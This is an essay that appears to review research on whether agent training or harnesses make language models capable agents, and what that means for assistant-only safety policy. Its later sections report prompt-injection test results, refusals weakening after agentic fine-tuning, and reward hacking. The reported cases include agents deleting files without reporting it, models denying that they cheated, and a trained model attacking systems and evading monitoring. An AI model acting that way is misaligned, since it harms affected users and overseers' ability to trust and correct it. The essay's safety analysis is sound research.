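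This affects the evidence that the gains carry over to new harnesses. The model trained in a simple loop with only a shell, much like mini-swe-agent. It also improved in Terminus-2 and Claude Code, which it hadn't trained in, but one of those comparisons relies on a public baseline and the other on 20 tasks. Both gains are large, though, so they count against the idea that training only fits a model to its harness.

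The trained model also took fewer steps, so it didn't score higher just by working longer. Its median run length fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

### Near-misses

The untrained model's failed DeepSWE runs often came close to passing, which suggests what the training changed. The median failed run passed 86% of the feature's tests, and 84% of the failed runs broke nothing that had worked before.

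One task listed 20 requirements for an addition to FastAPI, a framework for building web services. The untrained model built nearly all of it, but it defined two functions separately when the specification required them to belong to a particular object. It passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the 16 that checked for the functions on that object. The trained model put them there and passed all 137. The untrained model could clearly attach a function to an object, but it failed to carry this one detail from the specification into the finished work.

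Near-misses like this support the view that training mainly improves reliability, because slightly fewer slips can turn many near-misses into successes. Suppose every DeepSWE task had 20 requirements and the model had the same independent chance of meeting each one. To raise its score from 26.5% to 43.4%, the model would only have to raise that chance from 93.6% to 95.9%.

Mehta and colleagues found three other bad habits in the untrained model when they compared runs on the same tasks. It tested only the cases its code already handled, damaged features it was supposed to preserve, and checked its work against its own assumptions. One task was to write a solver for a two-dimensional equation. The untrained model wrongly decided that the problem was effectively one-dimensional, then tested its solver on data based on the same assumption. The trained model first picked a two-dimensional solution,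 worked out the input that would produce it, and used the pair to check its solver independently.

No training task involved equations of this kind, so the model must have already known the technique. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new subject knowledge. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by the same group, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3% after training on office tasks that included no software engineering.

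Mehta and colleagues mostly read runs on tasks that only the trained model had solved, so their examples don't show how common each habit is. The 86% figure covers only DeepSWE, and the untrained model might have been much further from success on Terminal-Bench 4 or SWE-Marathon.

Passing most of the tests doesn't always mean a program is nearly right, either. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied contest-style problems that a model answers with a single program. A brute-force program can pass many tests with the wrong approach, while one that needs only a minor fix can fail many. Rewarding models for the share of tests passed gave final results no better than a pass/fail reward. For one model, pass@1 was 40.9% with the share-based reward and 40.6% with pass/fail, while pass@16 was 55.6% and 57.6%, respectively.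 The share of tests passed is probably a better guide on DeepSWE, where many tests check separate requirements, but the missing 14% could still cover the hard part of some features.

### What a score of zero shows

On Terminal-Bench 4, the untrained model solved no tasks and the trained model solved five. This may not be a capability gain, because the untrained model had only one attempt at each task. If it had a 20% chance of solving each of those five tasks, it would still fail all five about a third of the time. In that case, training would only have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

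Much lower success rates also fit the result. A model with a 3% chance of solving each of the 66 tasks would score zero 13% of the time, but with 64 attempts at each task it would solve about 86% of them. Someone would have to run the untrained model many times on the five newly solved tasks to find out whether it could ever solve them.

### The dispute over mathematics

Researchers first ran this kind of repeated test on reasoning models, mostly without tools. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the models without this training caught up and then overtook them.

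For example, suppose a model solves problem A in half of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training soon raises its success on A to 95%. But with eight attempts per group, the model solves B at least once in only about 15% of groups, and the approach that sometimes worked on B may disappear as the model concentrates on what works for A. If it does, pass@1 over the two problems still rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

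Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the starting model sets the limit on what this training can achieve. They found that imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

Later work divides over this conclusion. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one camp that thinks reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills and another that thinks it can create complex new ones. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, and theoretical work suggesting that reinforcement learning often needs a starting model that already covers the desired behaviour well. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), says that training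 sharpens a model's choices on problems it already solves and may unlock new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability. Cai and colleagues' curriculum, which raised pass@256, is consistent with this, although it also included a few worked solutions.

A more detailed reply comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which compares 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

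change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

- Finishing is the change that comes from reaching an answer before the token limit more or less often.
- Reliability is the change that comes from being right more or less often once the model has finished.
- Reach is what the trained model scores on problems that the untrained model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

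Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and after further attempts or a closer reading, only about five still counted as such. Where the untrained models usually had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Under tight token limits, 82% of the change came from finishing. On one group of problems, with 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the untrained models 44%, but the untrained models reached 80% with 64,000.

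An agent can run out of turns or context in much the same way. If researchers test it only under a tight limit, they could mistake faster work for a new ability. But Yue and colleagues tested single answers without tools, and an agent gets new information after every action, so their result may not apply to agents.

### PASS@(k,T)

To test this, Zhai and colleagues designed PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with a limit of T rounds of tool calls per attempt. They used two kinds of questions, both of which take two searches. In bridge questions, like the one about the nationality of a film's director, the second search depends on the result of the first. In comparison questions, such as which of two magazines is older, the agent can plan both searches from the start.

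They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 questions of each kind. The search tool was simple and searched only ten paragraphs for each question. They then gave the trained and untrained agents 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five rounds of searching. The third group, mathematics problems with no tool, was a control. The table shows how many problems each agent solved at least once.

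| 100 problems of each type | Untrained | Trained | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that agent training "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary", especially on bridge questions. Only six bridge questions switched between solvable and unsolvable after training, which is too few to support that conclusion firmly. If training had no effect on which questions were solvable, each of the six would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Such switches happen easily, since three mathematics problems became solvable and three became unsolvable even though the agent had no tool and no training in mathematics.

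Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses (p ≈ 0.04), which is better evidence that something changed. But comparison questions had the same counts as bridge questions, which weakens the claim that bridge questions are special.

The trained agent answered 33.5% of bridge questions on its first try, slightly fewer than the untrained agent's 36.3%, even though GRPO rewards success in each attempt. Zhai and colleagues think the agent lost some reliability in exchange for capability. But it may simply have varied its attempts more. Over 64 attempts at a bridge question, it used an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches, compared with 40.1 before training. More variety can raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds without making any attempt better. A harness might achieve something similar by making the model's choices more random.

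Their own explanation, that training shifts the agent towards strategies it already had, also suggests a modest change. If it is right, the untrained agent could probably have answered the five new questions too, but so rarely that 64 attempts weren't enough. Neither agent gained much from more than two rounds of searching.

The evidence is stronger for the comparison with imitation. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on worked examples for the same 200 training questions. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitating agent never solved, while the imitating agent solved only one that the other never did (p ≈ 0.02). The imitating agent varied its searches little, averaging only 14.7 different search sequences per question. But its worked examples came from the dataset's annotations rather than real searches, so richer examples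 might have worked better.

### Recovering from mistakes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for trained agents in a broader follow-up, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, which tested them on coding, function calls, database queries and the game Frozen Lake. Unlike the mathematics models, the trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. However, their lead shrank when they had only a few turns, and on some tasks the untrained agents did better.

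To find out why, the researchers put a small model, Qwen3-4B, in the same situations before and after training and graded its next action. They calculated the exact value of every move in Frozen Lake and ran tests on the code from each step in the coding tasks. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of Frozen Lake situations and 46.8% of coding situations, so its individual decisions were no better on average.

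The pattern reversed when the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn. The trained model then made the better choice about two-thirds of the time in both tasks. Starting from the same mistakes, it completed 51.3% of Frozen Lake games and 38.5% of coding tasks, while the untrained model completed 38.6% and 22.9%. Both models had the same information in the same harness, so a thin wrapper alone wouldn't have closed this gap.

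Zhu and colleagues also suggest how training could help an agent solve new tasks without improving its individual steps. In a test on command-line tasks, most of the trained model's single actions were fairly likely under the untrained model, but a whole successful run was far more probable under the trained one. A long sequence of likely steps can still be very unlikely, and training may make the useful sequences common enough to appear. But their calculation measures the probability of the exact text, and the untrained model might have reached the same result with different commands.

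If recovery is the main benefit, agent training may help least where mistakes are permanent, as with payments. This weakens the argument that training matters most for actions that can't be retried. However, a four-billion-parameter model playing Frozen Lake is limited evidence about payments. Zhu and colleagues warn about the same risk, and found that varying the number of turns allowed during training improved results under tight limits.

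### Training the habits of a good harness

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tried to train a model to do what a good harness does. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, in mini-SWE-agent. First they built search procedures that made the original model try different places in the code and different kinds of repair. They recorded its runs on 230 problems from SWE-bench Verified and fine-tuned the same model on the better runs. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward correct repairs and tests that caught incorrect ones.

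The other 270 problems in SWE-bench Verified served as the main test. The table also shows a version that skipped the imitation stage.

| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | Imitation | Imitation, then RL | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% | 35.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@8 | 46.7% | 51.1% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, pass@1 | 2.3% | 15.7% | 20.2% | 15.5% |
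| SWE-Bench Pro, pass@8 | 7.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

On the 90 test problems from projects that supplied no training data, pass@1 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. The gain was about the same on the other test problems, so training did more than help the model recall particular projects.

On SWE-bench Verified, pass@8 rose by 14 points, more than the 11-point rise in pass@1. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite in mathematics, but eight attempts are far too few to rule out that training only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

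The result on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to explain as a gain in reliability. The fully trained model solved 20.2% of the problems in one attempt, almost three times as many as the untrained model solved in eight attempts. But imitation alone produced most of that rise, and reinforcement learning alone produced nearly the same score. Two such different methods may have led to almost the same improvement because they removed the same simple obstacle.

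In the run records for SWE-Bench Pro, 39.4% of the untrained model's runs had at least one formatting error or context overflow, and imitation training cut that to 25.7%. The untrained model ran tests in only 31% of its runs there, compared with 92% on SWE-bench Verified. A harness with clearer tool formats and required tests might have fixed some of these problems without training.

Part of the improvement came from better checking. Before training, the typical test that the model wrote contained no assertions, the statements that make a test fail when a result is wrong, so it could reject a wrong repair only if the program crashed. After both training stages, the typical test had 11 assertions. Mohsin and colleagues also combined the trained and untrained models. When the untrained model wrote the repairs, the share of problems solved was 31.9% if it also checked them and 36.5% if the trained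 model did. When the trained model wrote the repairs, the share was 38.5% with the untrained model checking and 43.0% with the trained model checking. A wrapper could therefore get some of the benefit by adding a trained checker to an untrained model, much as Jedi helped GPT-4o click in the right place.

Their best search harness also did well without training. It ran the model's own test with the repair and again with the repair undone, to check whether the repair changed the result. The untrained model solved 52.8% of all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with about three attempts per problem. The trained model solved 50.5% of the 270 test problems when it had eight attempts and chose one repair to submit. The comparison is rough because the problems differed and the untrained model's single-attempt score was about five points higher in the harness experiments. Still, an elaborate harness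 seems to have achieved about as much as training here, and training produced some of the same improvement in a single attempt.

### Models that start further from success

Results on DeepSWE give a rough idea of how much the starting point matters. Mohsin and colleagues' model solved none of the benchmark's 113 tasks before or after training. On 96 of the tasks, the untrained model failed every test of the requested feature in all eight attempts. Imitation training reduced that number only to 92. Kimi K2.7 Code, which often got most of a feature right, improved by at least 12 points on the same benchmark.

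Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result between the other two in *CodeMidas*. After they trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5, its DeepSWE score rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. The three teams used different training methods, so the models' starting points may not be the only reason the results differ. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that training helps a model finish tasks it can nearly do but adds little when the model is far from a solution.

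CodeMidas makes training tasks by removing a working function from an open-source project and asking the agent to rewrite it. Ye and colleagues collected 5,545 such tasks, after discarding those that a strong model always solved or always failed. After training, MiMo-V2.5 improved from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On ProgramBench, which asks for whole programs, the share of tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Programs that fail a few tests can count towards that share, so it doesn't show how many programs were complete. Ye and colleagues don't report how the untrained model would do with many attempts, so it's unclear whether the trained model can solve any tasks that the untrained one couldn't.

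The changes in behaviour were similar to those in the other coding experiments. During training, the agent's average number of code reads and searches before its first edit rose from 27 to 40, and it ran a wider range of checks after its last edit. Among runs on the same task at the same stage of training, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often. This doesn't prove the checks caused the success, since an agent may be more likely to write a check when the work is going well.

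MiMo-V2.5 used more turns on SWE-Bench Pro after training (50 instead of 37) but fewer on ProgramBench (123 instead of 155). Together with Kimi's shorter runs, this suggests that training doesn't simply make agents more persistent.

### Training on repairs outside the agent loop

If agents fail mainly because they handle long tasks badly, practicing one part of the job should help only a little. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at NVIDIA. Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to repair code in a single response. The model received a bug report and the relevant files, but couldn't run commands or look at other files. Another model graded its repair.

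They then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified. In a fixed workflow similar to the one used in training, its average score rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. In OpenHands, where the model had to find the bug and choose its own actions, the average rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, and pass@4 rose from 64.2% to 65.0%. A one-point gain is about five problems out of 500 and could be due to chance. The model had also imitated many recorded agent runs beforehand, so it may have had less left to learn.

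NVIDIA next trained the model on whole tasks inside OpenHands, using real tests to determine the reward. The finished model scored 50.2% in that harness. The versions may not be exactly comparable, but this stage doesn't seem to have added much either. The model did very well in mathematics and programming contests but fell well behind the similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on agent tasks. Yang and colleagues name stronger agent training as a priority for future work.

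## What the answer means for keeping AI systems as assistants

Under some proposals for safer AI, developers would build assistants, which answer questions and draft work for a person to use, but not agents that act on their own. A developer following such a proposal would sell chat models and not train them as agents. How much this would improve safety depends on where an agent's autonomy comes from.

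### What holding back would achieve

If a thin wrapper is enough to turn a chat model into a capable agent, declining to train agents does very little to keep AI systems as assistants. The agent loop is a short program, and anyone who can send prompts to a model can write one. AutoGPT could use GPT-4 without OpenAI building an agent. A company can cut off customers who run such loops on its servers, but it can't stop people who have downloaded an open-weight model. To keep chat models from being turned into agents, companies would have to limit how capable the models are or who can use them.

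If agents need training, the developer has considerable control over whether a model becomes one. Mehta and colleagues' training run took about 13,800 attempts at specially written tasks, far more than most users could arrange. The choice of tasks also matters, since Operator, which OpenAI trained to use websites, did worse than plain GPT-4o at several jobs in a terminal. A developer could therefore train agents for some kinds of work and leave out others, such as managing money. This would limit the agents' abilities in the omitted areas but not remove them, because habits like checking one's work carry over. Surge AI's training on office tasks, for example, also improved a model's software engineering.

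Developers also choose which benchmark scores to pursue. OpenAI trained Operator's model, CUA, to ask the user before it does anything consequential. But in a sample OSWorld prompt that OpenAI published, the user gives CUA full authority and adds, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." The benchmark measures whether an agent finishes alone, so a company that trained mainly for that score would have little reason to teach a model to ask permission. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who answers questions, so it is better suited to models that behave like assistants.

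If agent training mainly adds reliability, giving it up would delay and limit autonomy but not prevent it. In the simple model with independent steps, giving up training that halves the error rate would halve the length of task an agent can finish. At the pace METR measured, that is a delay of about four months. The delay would probably be longer if every developer gave up agent training, since some of the measured progress came from it.

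Unreliability also restrains some users more than others. A company can't let an agent pay invoices if it often gets them wrong. But a criminal who needs only one success and loses nothing by failing can use an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, because fifty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Unreliability probably protects more against an AI system that tries to escape its developer's control, because the system would have to get a long series of actions right without anyone noticing.

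### Christiano's argument for visible steps

Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that language model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He meant agents whose parts each solve a task people can understand and pass on their results in a form people can read.

He gave several reasons. A system like AutoGPT takes steps that a person would rate highly, given the goal, so it would avoid sub-plans that people would find unacceptable. It also doesn't need a measurable target to maximise, which removes the usual cause of reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of doing the job. Christiano thought such agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. If the harness did more of the work, developers could also reach a given level of ability with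 a weaker model, and he expected weaker models to be less prone to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims.

Christiano also thought that neglecting agents could be dangerous. If companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, a small later investment in agents could suddenly make existing models much more capable. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by a day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, when a day of preparation would be worth roughly twice as much. On those figures the gain and the loss cancel out, so he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents. But the argument counts against an assistant-only policy that discourages wrapping chat models as well as training agents end to end, because whoever abandoned the policy first could gain a large jump in capability.

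In the LessWrong thread on the post, Oliver Habryka objected that developers were unlikely to build this kind of agent. He expected them to train models end to end in complicated, game-like environments, so more of the planning would happen inside the model. He thought the results would be hard to audit and considered this among the worst ways to develop AI. Christiano replied that his argument was about better harnesses, not better end-to-end optimisation. The two disagreed mainly about what developers would do.

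Another participant asked why developers shouldn't rely on written reasoning and task decomposition alone. Christiano doubted that such systems could compete. He suggested using those methods to get better results, then training the model to reproduce them, rewarding good individual steps instead of final outcomes. For a coding agent, that could mean rewarding a sensible choice of file to inspect, whether or not the final program passes its tests. This approach falls between using a chat model without further training and rewarding it for whatever gets the job done.

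Habryka's forecast has been more accurate, since the leading developers now train their general models as agents. Few developers have tried to reach the frontier with the kind of agent Christiano favoured, so his claim about safety remains largely untested.

Some of the visibility he wanted remains, since agents still write much of their reasoning in words. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72% of cheating episodes. But Codex's compaction now passes along an encrypted item that users can't read. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that using reasoning monitors as part of the training reward can lead models to hide their cheating.

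### The reaction to Deep Research

When OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025, the alignment researcher Seth Herd called its task-based, end-to-end training "modestly bad news" on LessWrong. Herd worried that rewarding whole tasks could teach a model instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any task. Herd hadn't been sure that companies would choose this method, because building a harness might have been easier.

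Herd therefore wanted to know how much of Deep Research's ability came from training and how much from a better prompting scheme. If a harness could do as well, companies would have a less risky way to build the same product. BrowseMaster's later results suggest that a harness could provide much of the ability, but perhaps not all.

Another participant had already expected the news and suggested watching whether end-to-end training led models to protect their goals from change. It would be a bad sign if it did, but only mildly reassuring if it didn't, because web research doesn't require the full range of agency.

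### Safeguards that training can install

Agent training also lets developers teach caution about actions, which a chat model rarely needs. OpenAI trained CUA to ask for confirmation before it places an order or sends an email, and to decline some tasks, such as banking transactions.

In tests that OpenAI published in July 2025, the original Operator asked for confirmation in 90.8% of the cases where it should have, the o3 version in 92.1%, and ChatGPT agent in 91.0%. OpenAI considers the last figure an underestimate because of faults in the test. ChatGPT agent asked every time for financial transactions.

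A harness can sometimes do this without training. If an agent has a separate tool for sending payments, the harness can require approval for each use. But an agent that works with a mouse has no separate payment tool. A click on "Continue" might turn a page or buy a plane ticket, and something has to recognise the difference. OpenAI added protections outside the model as well, including one that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user stops watching.

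OpenAI also trained these models to resist prompt injection. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant planted instructions in 95% of visual-browser tests, compared with 82% for the original Operator and 89% for the o3 version. But when the instructions were to find and leak private data, it resisted in only 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the o3 version. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from OpenAI's tests of Deep Research with images. Five kinds of attack worked 5% to 19% of the time before the safety measures and at most 3% afterwards, though each figure rests on only about 30 cases. Determined attackers can still succeed. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and no model "came out clean".

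These safeguards came from training aimed at safety, not from rewards for finishing tasks. A developer could train a chat model to have the same safeguards without making it a better agent. This would be worth doing even under an assistant-only policy, because users will put some chat models into wrappers anyway.

### Refusals before and after training

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests in conversation, but often don't refuse the same kind of request when it arrives as a task. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open chat models before and after training them to imitate examples of harmless agent work. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful tasks before and after that training.

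| Model | Web tasks completed | Web tasks refused | Coding tasks completed | Coding tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8, then 61.9 | 31.7, then 7.9 | 43.4, then 66.1 | 15.2, then 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0, then 54.0 | 3.2, then 4.8 | 63.3, then 72.4 | 13.7, then 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3, then 57.1 | 3.2, then 12.7 | 58.3, then 86.0 | 6.0, then 3.1 |

All three models completed more harmful tasks after training, but not always because they refused less. Qwen refused more of the web tasks than before and still completed four times as many, because it had become better at using websites. On the coding tasks, refusals fell for all three models, as well as for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the training did seem to weaken the safeguard there.

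A harness could repair much of the damage. Hahm and colleagues had a program add a suitable opening sentence to the agent's responses, which raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on coding tasks. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8%.

That study used imitation. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) provide the best controlled evidence on reinforcement learning, in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They trained Qwen and Llama chat models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer factual questions with a search engine. Ordinary refusals barely changed, with the refusal score going from 91.8% to 92.5% for Qwen and from 96.2% to 97.1% for Llama. But the safe behaviour became more fragile. In a stress test of the safeguards, the trained models searched for harmful material much more readily than the originals,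 and the safety score of their searches was up to 69% lower.

The researchers attribute the loss of safety to the reward, which favours searches that closely match the user's question. This conflicts with the chat model's habit of redirecting a harmful question to a safer one. When they added a penalty for searches whose internal representation moved in a harmful direction, the models regained their original level of safety within 200 training steps and answered questions just as accurately. The loss therefore came from the lack of such a penalty in the reward, and a developer who tests for it can correct it.

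Further training doesn't always weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning chat models on general instructions often weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on specific tasks, none of them agent tasks, mostly changed refusal rates by only a few points. ChatGPT agent, a finished product, matched o3 on OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests and generally did better on a harder one. But it refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks than the o3 version of Operator (89% versus 98%).

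### Cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the verifier accepts, which can include cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

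GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among the 20 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. These recent models have presumably all had agent training, so the rates can't show whether that training increases cheating. But they do show that trained agents can differ widely in how often they cheat, even when the same company made them.

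A low cheating rate on ordinary work may not last when the work gets harder. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

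Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mostly imitation, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, cheated in 13.9%. This comparison is suggestive, but Thaman acknowledges that all of the models' later training differed. R1-Zero was also trained for reasoning rather than tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to use computers, never cheated in the same tests.

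Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they used reinforcement learning to train a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. The starting model never made unauthorised cyberattacks in their simulations. The trained model learned to cheat, and in new situations it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It also tried to get around safety monitoring.

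The result is partly reassuring about the instrumental goals that worried Herd. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, and the model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy, though this also made the problem hard to detect. A model can also do serious damage without lasting goals of its own. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

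Serious reward hacking therefore arrived before agents became as useful as people, contrary to Christiano's hope. In November 2026, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed more than half of the projects. But the agents that cheated had learned from measurable rewards, which Christiano had wanted to avoid, and their cheating supports his reason for worrying about such rewards.

Instructions in a wrapper do little to stop a model that has learned to cheat. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts whether or not the prompt asked it not to. Closing the loopholes works better. When Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, cheating fell by 88% and the agents completed just as many tasks. Developers can do the same to training environments, and NIST, the US standards agency, says they must design training tasks carefully to prevent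 cheating. Qi and colleagues warn that this will take a lot of effort, because cheating is hard to remove from very large training runs and will probably get harder to remove as models improve.
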